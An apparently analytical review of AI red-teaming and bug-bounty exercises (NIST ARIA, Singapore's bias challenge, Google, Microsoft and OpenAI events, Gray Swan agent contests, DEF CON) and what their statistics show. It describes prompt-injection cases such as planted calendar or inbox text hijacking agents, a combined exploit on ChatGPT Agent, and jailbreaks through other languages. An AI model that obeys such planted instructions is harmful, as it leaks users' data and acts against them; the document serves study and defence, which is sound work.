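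Four annotators made 964 risk assessments, about two per conversation. They recorded a guardrail violation in 185 of these and none in 445. In another 111 they could not tell, even though they had the written limits. In the remaining 223, they were not asked about violations because of an earlier answer.

NIST also reports "calibrated" answers, with 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Calibration normally means getting annotators to apply the same standard. Violations made up 29% of definite answers before calibration and 18% after. If the two sets of conversations were comparable, more than a third of the apparent violation rate depended on how annotators understood the question.

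NIST combined annotations and questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. It published three examples:

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the rows because they describe different applications and tasks. The highest score, indicating the most risk exposed, came from red teaming for the travel adviser, from ordinary users for the television guide, and from a script of eight prompts for the meal planner.

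These scores cover validity and reliability in general. Red teaming also scored higher than ordinary use for all three applications on the narrower question of whether an application had violated its guardrails (3.87 against 3.42, 5.40 against 3.26, and 4.24 against 2.50). This is modest evidence that people find more violations when they are trying to cause them. It does not show whether organisers should select those people, and the scores come without margins of error.

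### From the online round to CAMLIS

The organisers drew a second team from the 30 highest scorers in the online round, which had been open to people from any profession. The team met in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues say that, despite being selected by score, the team still had a broad mix of backgrounds.

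A test score is a better basis for selection than an applicant's description of their own skill, but some high scorers will have been lucky. If scores followed a bell curve, the top 30 of 457 would average about two standard deviations above the mean. If only half the variation in scores came from lasting skill, they would be expected to average about one standard deviation above it the next time. The second event also had different targets, so their advantage may have been even smaller.

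Those targets were office products that used generative AI. Four owners had applied to have their systems tested, which included tools for turning text into video and answering questions about a user's documents. Participants worked in two teams and tried to produce failures in six categories of risk from NIST's guidance on generative AI. They also had to judge whether the categories were useful for red teaming, and experience in law or policy might matter as much for that task as skill at attacking models.

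Published head counts differ. *Red Teaming 2*, a participant's account, reports over 500 people in the online round, while the organisers' paper reports 457. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports around 40 researchers at the two-day event, although the organisers chose participants from only 30 high scorers. Some counts may include staff or people who signed up without enrolling.

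### The unpublished results

According to The Decoder, the CAMLIS teams found 139 new ways to bypass AI safeguards, but the results never became public, reportedly for political reasons.

Later publications are consistent with the claim that the results were held back. In 2025, Kennedy and colleagues described the event's design but did not say how many flaws were found, and they still called the government partner "undisclosed". NIST's November 2025 report on the pilot covers the three household scenarios but not the office products.

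The political explanation is less certain. The Decoder attributes it to other reports, and Kennedy and colleagues give no reason why the CAMLIS results were held back. The product owners might also have wanted time to repair their products, or objected to publication. ARIA did not stop altogether, since NIST published a planning manual for similar evaluations in September 2026.

The number 139 is hard to interpret without the results. If 30 people worked for two full days, they found about 2.3 flaws per person per day, which sounds like a lot. But the six broad categories could include anything from leaked private documents to a rude sentence, and "new" could mean new to the teams, the owners or everyone. In the *ARIA Design Document*, NIST planned to release anonymised conversations after each ARIA evaluation series. Doing the same for CAMLIS would let outsiders grade the findings.

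The organisers could also have easily tested the value of their selection by inviting another 30 people at random from the online round and giving them the same products. A large difference between the groups would have shown that qualifying scores predicted success on real software.

### How Singapore chose its experts

The fullest account of the other exercise is IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), written with Humane Intelligence. To find people in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, IMDA worked with one partner institute in each of nine countries: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Fifty-four people came to Singapore in November 2024. According to IMDA, most of them were not AI experts.

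However, many of the partners were technology organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and NAVER, a South Korean internet company. The University of Tokyo (2024) reported that Japan's six participants came from two universities, a national research centre for language models, the Japan AI Safety Institute and the Japan Deep Learning Association. Such bodies can employ excellent linguists, but they are less likely to have contact with a village schoolteacher or a disability campaigner, who might recognise other kinds of bias. IMDA acknowledges that such small groups may not have represented the variety within each country.

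Participants helped set the scope, which is rare in developers' bounties. In two online workshops before the event, IMDA asked each participant for at least ten examples of bias and had them vote on the categories that mattered most in their country. IMDA then settled on four shared categories: gender; geography or national identity; race, religion or ethnicity; and socio-economic status. A fifth category covered biases specific to one country.

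Indian participants asked to add caste as a bias category. Vietnamese participants wanted to test prejudice against younger people, because their society tends to give older people more respect. South Koreans added physical appearance, which was already in the American bias test that IMDA had used as a starting point, but which IMDA had left off its own list. Local experts therefore contributed mainly their knowledge of details within the categories, such as which region people mocked, which names suggested which group, and which idioms carried an insult.

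### Everyday questions and a scoring rule

IMDA wanted to know how bias appears in normal use, so it told participants to behave like ordinary users and avoid hacking techniques. Someone who had won money by disguising questions about weapons could not have used most of that skill here. The distinction between ordinary use and hacking was not strict, though, because the instructions included tips for getting past content checks, and one recommended example openly asserted that women cannot hold positions of authority.

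The participants tested four models under code names, and each country was assigned three of them. A successful attempt earned three points if it took one prompt, two if it took two and one if it took three. Attempts that took more than three prompts earned nothing. Teams also received bonuses for covering several categories, exploring one in depth or finding unusual examples.

IMDA reports that 86.1% of successful attempts at the in-person event needed only one prompt, and presents this as a sign of how easily bias appears. But the percentage mostly reflects the scoring rule, which gave participants a strong incentive to succeed with one prompt and none to continue past three. IMDA chose this rule because short examples are easier to turn into automated tests. The many single-prompt successes still show that biased responses are easy to find.

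### One annotator per country

Participants flagged answers they thought were biased and explained why, and annotators then decided whether each flag was valid. IMDA's associates graded the English answers, while each country had one annotator for its regional language. The regional annotators were probably among the 54 visitors. IMDA says participants averaged about 30 successes each, which fits its total of 1,335 if nine of the 54 were annotating instead of competing. If so, the people grading the regional answers came from the same small national groups as the people submitting them.

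Annotators had half a day of training, which included difficult cases where a stereotype overlapped with a fact. In one case from the challenge, a model suggested cities in the Indian state of Bihar to a Bihari man looking for a partner. A participant flagged the answer as too narrow, but IMDA thought it might reflect the common preference for a partner from a similar background. In another kind of case, a model said that one profession paid more than another, which may be true.

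IMDA and Humane Intelligence kept the final say over disputed scores, but their tables still list 17 of the 2,209 flagged answers as disputed (13 in English and four in regional languages). Disagreement was impossible where a language had only one annotator, so the low number is not evidence that annotators agreed. IMDA concluded that regional languages needed more than one annotator. Annotators also complained that they had too little time, and some would have preferred a sliding scale to a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful".

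A second annotator would make it possible to measure agreement beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people each mark 67% of answers as biased without reading them. They will still agree on about 56% of them (0.67² + 0.33²). If real annotators agree on 80%, the usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, is

(0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.55,

so they have achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on chance. A figure like this for each language would show how far to trust the results.

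### The rates by language

Annotators accepted 49.2% of flagged answers in English and 67.2% in regional languages.

| Type of bias | Accepted in English | Accepted in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2% of 218 | 69.6% of 352 |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9% of 180 | 64.8% of 330 |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% of 207 | 63.8% of 298 |
| Socio-economic status | 46.2% of 145 | 66.2% of 281 |
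| Country-specific | 44.3% of 79 | 77.3% of 119 |
| All | 49.2% of 829 | 67.2% of 1,380 |

IMDA calls these figures "success rates" and interprets them as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English. It lists Korean, Malay, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese as languages with relatively high rates, and Mandarin and Hindi as exceptions to the general decline. It does not publish a figure for each language.

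The percentages are calculated only from flagged answers, so they are not attack success rates. For example, a participant might send 100 prompts in each language. If she flags 20 English answers and the annotator accepts 10, the English rate is 50%. If she flags 10 Malay answers and the annotator accepts 7, the Malay rate is 70%, even though the model gave fewer biased answers in Malay.

The gap between English and the regional languages is too large to plausibly be due to chance alone, but the graders also differed. IMDA's associates, who graded in English, may have been stricter than the national annotators or less able to recognise a local insult. The country-specific category had the lowest acceptance rate in English and the highest in regional languages. Models may handle caste or regional prejudice worse in Hindi or Vietnamese. The national annotators may also have understood complaints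 that IMDA's associates missed, or accepted complaints too readily.

Individual languages are also hard to compare because countries had different sets of models, and some models wrote poorly in a language or replied in the wrong one. For reasons like these, IMDA treats its findings as indicative.

In the regional round, IMDA asked participants to enter the same prompt in English and in their own language, side by side. IMDA does not report how many prompts produced bias in only one of the two languages. That count could have provided much better evidence than the exercise produced, because the question and the tester would have been the same in both languages.

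### The experts and the online participants

In December, IMDA ran an online version for 308 people from seven countries. Participants could log in at any time over twelve days, and IMDA added Tamil to the list of languages.

| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54, probably including nine annotators | 308 |
| Testing time | Half a day | Twelve days, at times of their choosing |
| Flagged answers | 2,209 | 3,104 |
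| Accepted answers | 1,335 | 1,887 |
| Share accepted | 60.4% | 60.8% |

Annotators accepted almost exactly the same share of flags from the invited experts and the online participants. If the experts were much better at recognising bias, we might expect a higher share of their flags to pass. The experts did produce more accepted answers per person, about 30 compared with six online, but they had travelled to Singapore and set aside time for the exercise.

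The online group is the closest thing to a control group in either exercise, but it is a poor one. IMDA does not describe the online participants' professions, so they may have had similar expertise to the in-person group. The two groups also covered different countries. If the online group worked more in regional languages, where annotators accepted more flags, its overall rate could be higher even if it performed worse within each language. IMDA analysed only the in-person event in detail and did not investigate the comparison.

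### What local knowledge found

The individual examples are stronger evidence for using local experts than the totals are. One participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. Singaporeans would recognise the stereotypes at once, but a skilled jailbreaker from elsewhere could easily miss them.

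One such answer is still weak evidence that the model is biased. If the model always used one name from each group and assigned the crimes at random, it would produce this combination one time in six. Thirty repetitions should give about five matches by chance, so twenty matches would be convincing. Unlike McGregor and colleagues' judges, annotators in Singapore could accept a single answer.

In another example, Thai participants gave the model a false and insulting meaning for an idiom about women, and the model repeated it. Only someone who knew the idiom could have spotted the mistake, but the participants had supplied the insult themselves. IMDA raises a related problem with questions that force a model to choose between two groups. The model may pick whichever group is named first, so testers should repeat the question with the order reversed.

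These cases make it plausible that experienced attackers without local knowledge would have missed some of the biases, but the exercise did not test this. A proper comparison would give local participants and experienced outside attackers the same models, instructions and time. Several annotators for each language would then grade the combined answers without knowing who had submitted them. Adding a third group, outside attackers who had read the workshop examples, would show whether local people need to do the testing themselves or their knowledge is mainly needed to decide what to look for and to judge the answers.

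IMDA plans to build automated tests from the data because human testing and annotation take so much effort. Those tests can check new models with little effort for prejudices that participants have already described, but finding others will still require someone who recognises them. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later round, with over 80 participants from 14 countries, that tested whether AI applications leak data. That round therefore cannot show whether the biases found in 2024 have become less common.

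## Invited live-hacking events for AI products

Participants in Singapore's later round looked for data leaks, as security researchers also do at live-hacking events. At these events, a company invites a few dozen researchers to attack its products alongside its own engineers, usually for a few days. Google and Microsoft have both held events that covered their AI products. They pay mainly for flaws that let an attacker read another person's data or use another person's permissions, and care little at these events about whether someone can get a chatbot to write something harmful.

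### Google's bugSWAT

Google runs invite-only events called bugSWAT. Researchers at one on its language-model products filed 35 reports and earned more than $87,000, according to the company's review of 2024 (Google, 2025). The title of one issue listed in the review, "From Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration", suggests that planted text made the Bard chatbot send out a user's private data. Google held its first bugSWAT dedicated to AI in Tokyo in April 2025 (Google, 2026).

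A third event took place in October 2025 at Google's security conference in Mexico City. Over three days, 38 researchers attended training and attacked AI products, Android and Google Cloud, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event*. They filed nearly three reports each on average, but these include reports on Android and Google Cloud, so the total isn't a count of AI flaws.

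| Event | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model products, in the review of 2024 | 35 | Over $87,000 | About $2,500 |
| AI, Tokyo, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| AI, Android and Cloud, Mexico City, October 2025 | 107 | $458,000 | About $4,300 |

Google paid far less per report through its open AI bug bounties. In their first year, it received over 150 reports and paid over $55,000, or about $370 each. The bugSWAT event in the same review paid nearly seven times as much per report. Invited researchers may well have found more serious flaws, but Google may also have paid higher rates at the event or directed them to products where a flaw is worth more. Google said that one in six of the open reports led to key improvements but gave no such figure for the event.

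### Microsoft's Zero Day Quest

Microsoft's Zero Day Quest combined an open round with an invitation-only live event. Anyone could enter the open round, called the Research Challenge, which ran from 19 November 2024 to 19 January 2025 and which Microsoft used to find people for the live event. Microsoft also invited the ten highest-ranked researchers on each of its 2024 leaderboards for Azure, Dynamics and Office. Because those leaderboards covered cloud and business software, someone whose best work was on AI might have had to qualify through the open round, even though Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, was a main target.

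Invited researchers could report flaws from 3 March to 3 April 2025, and Microsoft selected 45 people to come to its campus in Redmond. Most of the testing period fell before the on-site gathering. For the 2026 event, Microsoft replaced the leaderboards with criteria based on recent achievement. Researchers needed either more than one valid report in the past year and an award for a critical or high-impact flaw in cloud or AI products, or a place among the top earners in a new open round. Microsoft again limited the event to 45 people and paid for their flights up to a fixed amount.

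The 2025 event covered Copilot, Azure, Microsoft 365, and Microsoft's identity services and business applications. During the event, Microsoft doubled its usual rewards for a prompt injection that stole a Copilot user's data without the user doing anything, and for a leak of sensitive data between Copilot customers. Other Copilot flaws earned an extra 50%.

Such bonuses give researchers a reason to hold back flaws they have already found. Suppose an invited researcher finds a flaw in February that would earn $10,000 if she reported it immediately or $20,000 if she waited until March, but nothing if someone else reported it first. Waiting pays as long as she thinks the chance of someone else reporting it first is below one half. With a bonus of 20%, the chance would have to be below about 17%. Some of an event's reports may therefore describe flaws that the company would have heard about sooner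 without the event.

Microsoft also set challenges with hidden "flags", pieces of information that a researcher could reach only by breaking in. It offered $50,000 to the first person who used their own account to read a particular Copilot user's conversation history. The top prize was $100,000, for reaching a document or an email inside another organisation's account. Microsoft had not planted a flaw that led to the flags, so an unclaimed prize could mean either that the protection was sound or that nobody had found a way in. Microsoft mentioned the challenges in its summary of the event but did not report whether anyone had won one.

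Researchers were attacking live services that customers were using, which explains much of the rulebook. They could create test accounts and break into those, but had to stop and contact Microsoft if they came across anyone else's data. They also had to stop once they had shown that they could run code on a server. Microsoft banned phishing, attempts to overload a service and automated testing that generated heavy traffic. The 2026 rules also forbade extracting model weights or training data, and using anyone else's passwords, even ones already leaked in public. A criminal could start with a leaked password, so the event tested only some of the attacks that Microsoft might face.

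### What Microsoft's totals leave open

Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) reports more than 600 submissions and more than $1.6 million in awards, out of a possible $4 million. At the 2026 event, researchers earned $2.3 million from a pool of $5 million. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest* says about 80 of the 700 submissions revealed high-impact flaws in cloud and AI services. Many of these flaws involved weak identity controls or poor separation between customers.

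It is hard to judge the value of selection from these totals, because each combines the open round with the invited event. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* likewise gives one figure for both stages in 2026. Microsoft must know which stage each report came from. If it published the number of people, valid reports and serious flaws for each stage, outsiders could compare an open crowd with a selected group on broadly similar products, and could follow the people who took part in both. They would still need to account for the bonuses and for flaws already reported in the open round.

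Microsoft is much more open about individual flaws than the biology bounties are. It encourages researchers to publish their findings once it has fixed the problem, and it promised a public identifier for every critical flaw. A description of a repaired access control gives an attacker little help, whereas a published jailbreak may still work elsewhere. The freedom to publish may also attract people who would not sign a broad non-disclosure agreement.

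### OpenAI's planned security sprint

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced that outside researchers would join its next internal security sprint, a short period when staff focus on finding and fixing weaknesses. It named one partner, Cathedral Systems, whose researchers will work with OpenAI's teams and use OpenAI's models to attack its defences. OpenAI has brought in a company, whereas Google and Microsoft invited individuals. OpenAI also mentioned "new researchers and security partners", so others may take part.

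The scope is broad. OpenAI refers to its systems, defences and platforms, and TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* describes the target as AI infrastructure. There are no results yet, and Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí*, a Czech news report, says the work with Cathedral was still in preparation.

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an earlier sprint in which the company mobilised more than 250 people and used its latest cybersecurity models to find, check and repair flaws. According to Centrum.cz, a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers took part. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to investigate suspected flaws, reproduce them in an isolated environment and prepare repairs.

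In these sprints, the AI models are mainly tools for attacking other software. The number of flaws found in the next sprint would not show how much the outsiders contributed, because OpenAI's staff and its automated "Defense Factory" search the same systems. OpenAI could measure the outsiders' contribution by recording who found each flaw first and whether its automated search later found it unaided. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI has also promised short campaigns within its standing security bounty, with separate bonuses for people who test new features. These campaigns would be closer to Google's and Microsoft's events, though OpenAI has not said they will be invitation-only.

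### Why a fix is easier to verify

Suppose a company's AI assistant can search employees' files, and Bob gets it to show him Alice's salary letter. Security people call this broken access control. Reviewers don't need to judge how harmful the letter is, because the company's records show that Bob has no permission to read it. They can check for the flaw by signing in to a test account with Bob's permissions and repeating the request.

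The fix can be just as definite. If the server checks Bob's permissions before passing any file to the assistant, the model never receives Alice's letter and cannot reveal it, however Bob words his request. Engineers can repeat the test automatically whenever they change the software. Preventing harmful text is less certain because the dangerous knowledge is usually already in the model. Training or a filter makes the model less likely to reveal it, but a differently worded request may still work.

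Permission checks alone cannot stop prompt injection. If a message in Alice's inbox contains an instruction to forward her salary letter to a stranger, the assistant has permission to read the letter because it is acting for Alice. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate access on their behalf. Training the model to ignore such instructions makes the attack less likely to work. Blocking the assistant from sending anything to an address Alice has not approved stops this theft even when the model is tricked.

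In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent and found an attack that used both kinds of weakness. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) explains that CAISI's experts found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed impossible to exploit, then got past OpenAI's protections by combining them with a hijack of the agent. The complete attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

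Engineers would need different tests to confirm that each part of that attack was fixed. If OpenAI had only trained the agent to resist hijacking, its engineers would have had to repeat the attack many times. Sixty failures in a row would rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 5%, and only for the versions of the attack they tried. If OpenAI repaired the software vulnerabilities, the engineers could check directly that the steps exploiting them no longer worked, and the attack would fail even if the agent were hijacked.

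Even a reliable test of a repair covers only the reported route. Another part of the product may fetch files without checking permissions, and a large cloud service has many parts that could have this flaw. Companies that can easily verify each repair can still not know how many flaws remain.

### What software bounties show about invited groups

Google and Microsoft invite people largely because of their past findings. Research on ordinary software bounties gives some idea of what such a group can deliver, and for how long.

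The clearest advantage of invited programmes is that a larger share of their reports are valid. At the rates Bugcrowd gave in 2015, staff read nearly three reports for each valid one in a private programme and between five and six in a public one. A private programme therefore needs about half as many reports to produce the same number of valid finds. If it receives only a quarter as many, it produces about half the valid finds, though its staff have far less to read.

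The best-known study of how finds decline is *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* by Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), who analysed bounties on HackerOne. They found that the probability of finding bugs fell roughly in proportion to

1/*t*^0.4,

where *t* is the time since the programme's launch. On this curve, the rate after a year is about a fifth of the rate after the first week (52^−0.4 ≈ 0.21). Adding up the finds over time gives a total that grows as *t*^0.6, so the first month would supply about 23% of the first year's finds, compared with 8% if the rate were constant.

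The decline has at least two causes. The easy flaws run out, and researchers leave for newer programmes, where they have a better chance of being the first to find a flaw. A company that sees fewer reports may have safer software, or it may have lost researchers' attention. Maillart and colleagues also found that later bugs earned higher rewards on average, which suggests that the remaining flaws were harder to find or more serious.

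Maillart and colleagues also concluded that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given programme. Suppose a researcher has a one-in-two chance of finding a first bug, a one-in-four chance of then finding a second, one in eight for a third, and so on. She would find about 0.64 bugs on average, however long she stays (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/64 + …). Ten such researchers who all looked in different places would average more than six between them. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to differences in people's skills and habits of mind, and they recommend that programmes keep bringing in new researchers.

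Zrahia and colleagues saw a rise in new flaws when private Bugcrowd programmes opened to the public, which fits this explanation, although the publicity may account for part of the rise. A company could get some of the same benefit while keeping its programme private by replacing some of the participants. Microsoft's open qualifying round does this to some extent by giving newcomers a chance to qualify each year.

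Written rules may also affect the results. *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) compared the rules of 111 HackerOne programmes with their results. Programmes with longer, more detailed rules tended to resolve more bugs. Clear rules may keep researchers from wasting time on bugs the company will not accept. But busy programmes also have more disputes and more reason to write long rules, so the correlation does not show that longer rules would help.

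Higher rewards seem to have only a small effect on the number of valid reports. Using HackerOne data, Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated in *Hacking for Good* that a 10% increase in rewards brings 1% to 2% more valid reports, an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. If that held for a fourfold increase, reports would rise by only 15% to 32%. Higher rewards might still attract better researchers or lead to more serious finds, which a count of reports would miss. The low elasticity also suggests that people take part for other reasons, such as reputation, learning or enjoyment, and a live event may offer more of these than a web form does.

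None of these results shows that outsiders find flaws that a company's own staff would miss. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* by Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) comes closer, comparing the kinds of flaw that insiders and outsiders reported in the Chromium and Firefox browsers. These differed enough for the researchers to conclude that bounties complement internal security teams. Both bounties were open to anyone, so the result supports using outsiders in general but offers no evidence about inviting a selected few.

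### Which findings carry over to AI models

Most of this research should apply directly to flaws such as Bob's access to Alice's letter, because an AI assistant is partly ordinary software, a reviewer can confirm the flaw, and the engineers can usually remove it. Invited researchers should send fewer worthless reports, and they should find fewer flaws over time as they run out of things they know how to look for.

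The benefit of new participants probably extends to jailbreaks. Like software researchers, people who attack models have favourite techniques, and a group that has tried all of its own may make no progress until someone brings a new one. Outside experts broke Anthropic's two-stage system after its bounty participants had failed, which is consistent with this, although the experts also had automated tools. A non-disclosure agreement could make new recruits even more valuable, because it limits how much testers can learn from people outside the programme.

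The decline in reports as a bounty ages is less likely to carry over in the same form. Repairing an ordinary bug leaves one fewer to find, but a modest variation on a jailbreak may get through a filter trained to block the original, so the supply of flaws may shrink more slowly. A new model can also introduce new flaws, and developers now release models so often that a bounty may never reach the long, quiet stage that Maillart and colleagues observed. If reports do dwindle while the same model is in use, the developer still has to find out whether testers tried and failed or went elsewhere.

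Counts of valid and duplicate reports are the hardest results to transfer from conventional software to AI models. If two people read the same forbidden file through the same faulty check, the developer can see from the code that they found one bug. When two people use different stories to get the same forbidden answer from a model, the developer often cannot tell whether they found one weakness or two until it has tried to fix the first.

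## Open competitions and automated attackers as a comparison

An open competition can produce tens of thousands of successful attacks, and it can be hard to tell which ones exploit the same weakness. These contests are still a useful comparison because they show what people find when nobody selects the participants. Some researchers have also run automated attackers against the same targets.

### The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge

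One of the largest open contests ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on the Arena, a website run by the security company Gray Swan. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sponsored it alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou, Lin and colleagues report that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and that more than 62,000 succeeded.

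The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and rules that forbade a particular outcome. One agent worked as a medical clerk, for example, and entrants tried to get it to reveal another patient's records. Entrants talked to the agent directly in some scenarios, but in others they could only plant text where the agent would read it, such as in a calendar listing or a CV.

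Twenty-two models powered the agents, including several not yet released. The Arena hid the models' names, so entrants could not target a developer they thought had weak safeguards. New scenarios and agents appeared in four weekly waves, which gave late entrants a chance to be first on some of them.

The prize pool of $171,800, less than $3 per successful attack, rewarded total successes, speed, and being the first to break a model. Paying for total successes encourages people to reuse an attack that works, so the 62,000 successes could represent far fewer flaws.

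For some scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. For others, three language models voted on whether the attack had succeeded, and some scenarios used both. Entrants whose attacks failed could appeal a limited number of times a day, first to a stronger model and then to human experts at AISI.

This appeals process could correct only wrongful rejections, because entrants had no reason to appeal when their attacks passed. When Zou and colleagues read a sample of submissions, they found some that had passed without meeting the goal. One scenario required the agent to overcharge for insulin while knowing that this was wrong. An entrant persuaded it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated as usual, which made the higher price seem fair. Zou and colleagues do not estimate how many successes were like this, but they applied a stricter grader before reusing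 any of the attacks.

Dividing the 62,000 successful attacks by the 1.8 million attempts gives a success rate of about 3.4%. The published rate is 12.7%, apparently because Zou and colleagues divide by user sessions, which can contain several attempts.

| What the agent did | Success rate, direct attacks | Success rate, planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
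| Pursued a forbidden objective | 7.0% | No figure |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted text succeeded almost five times as often as direct attacks. The two kinds of attack came from different scenarios, so easier tasks may explain some of the gap. But the gap is large enough to suggest that these agents had much weaker defences against text they read while working than against their own users.

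Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour that entrants targeted. This makes the contest a poor test of whether experts find more than a crowd. Experts could have caused these failures faster, but they could not have found a scenario that the crowd had missed.

### Attacks that work on several models

Zou and colleagues replayed successful attacks on models other than the ones they were written for. Attacks that had beaten robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The team also built a benchmark of 4,700 attacks from the contest and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not taken part. The models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one try per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten. These rates are high partly because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on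 at least one model.

A second Gray Swan contest, in late 2025, measured transfer between models more precisely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000. Entrants planted text meant to hijack an agent, and in nearly all the scenarios the agent's final reply to its user also had to show no sign of the hijacking. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

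The team then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the 276 that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. A contest that scores every success equally therefore undervalues the most informative attacks. An organiser with a small invited group could reasonably have the group attack the most robust model available, because whatever it finds will probably affect other models too.

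Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and gave the British and American government institutes the full set. It published only 95 attacks, all against Qwen, after checking that they did not work on any closed model.

This second contest's organisers asked developers to switch off any separate filters, so the success rates describe the models alone. Anthropic's bounties, by contrast, tested models behind filters. The organisers also judged each attack only once during the contest, and many attacks failed when repeated on the same model.

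### What eleven tasks show about the spread of skill

HackerOne and Hack The Box, a security training company, ran a contest in September 2025 that shows more clearly how far entrants differed. Bozdemir and colleagues counted 504 registrants, 217 of them active. About 98% of the active players solved the first task, but only 34% solved the last, which required several steps.

The 98% is inflated because it counts only "active" players, defined as those who solved at least one task, and leaves out anyone who tried but solved none. Of all registrants, 42% solved the first task and 15% solved the last. Some of this decline occurred because people left, as 47 active players never opened the final task. Of the 170 who did, 44% solved it.

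The results also suggest that organisers can identify capable people in advance. Bozdemir and colleagues report that 73 of the 124 entrants who solved at least ten tasks also solved the last one, compared with one of the other 93. This comparison is partly circular, because the last task counts towards the ten. A fairer comparison, calculated from their figures, groups entrants by the first ten tasks only. Of the 123 entrants who solved all ten, 72 (59%) also solved the last task, compared with two of the other 94.

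An organiser who used the first ten tasks as an entrance test would have invited about a quarter of the registrants, including 72 of the 74 who solved the final task. But free time may partly explain why the same people did well on the early tasks and the final one. Someone who did well because they had ten free days might do less well in an invited round held during a busy month.

### Paid flaw reports at DEF CON

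Contests with set tasks can reward only failures the organisers have thought of. The 2024 exercise at DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas, instead paid people for written reports of flaws in the open model OLMo. McGregor and colleagues describe the exercise from the judges' side. The winner of the prize for best single submission wrote a post about taking part for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

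The winner began with an ordinary jailbreak, using languages other than English to get the model to describe a biological attack. The judges suggested improvements, the winner added some statistics, and the report earned a bounty. On the second day, the organisers added a category for substantial flaws, which required hundreds of samples as evidence. They also began to require submissions in English, because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. The English requirement made judging practical, but it would have ruled out the winner's first report and flaws like those IMDA's participants found in regional languages.

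After talking to an organiser, the winner stopped trying to get past the safeguards and looked for gaps in the model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limitations. The card had no information on whether the model was suitable for legal advice. When the winner posed as a lawyer and asked about laws that did not exist, the model summarised them. The winner's first report contained eight such prompts. The judges said it was promising but needed twenty, so the winner wrote twelve more. The model card was then updated with a warning that the model might give professional advice by accident and could not replace a qualified professional.

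Getting a language model to invent a law took little technical skill. The winner credited knowing that models make things up, remembering the trouble lawyers got into with ChatGPT, and understanding what the judges meant by a flaw. The judges' advice also mattered, since an automated grader would probably have rejected the eight-prompt report without explaining how to improve it. The exercise shows that an open event can produce a finding that changes a model's documentation if the rules allow such findings and people are available to read the reports.

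### People and automated search on the same defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, compares people with automated attackers more directly. It examines twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but they usually used a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated attack. Attacks that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

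One study compared an automated attack method with human attackers. In the automated method, one language model wrote new versions of an attack and another rated how close each had come to working. Over many rounds, the program kept the most promising versions and asked for improvements. The people came from an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected set of defended targets that both attacked, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, the people collectively succeeded every time, and fixed attacks never succeeded.

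The participants were volunteers competing for prizes, so most would have earned nothing. Nasr and colleagues describe the result as evidence for the value of human experts, but they do not report how much experience the participants had. Scoring also favoured short attacks, and the person with the shortest one on each challenge won $200. That gave people a reason to keep working on a target after they had broken it.

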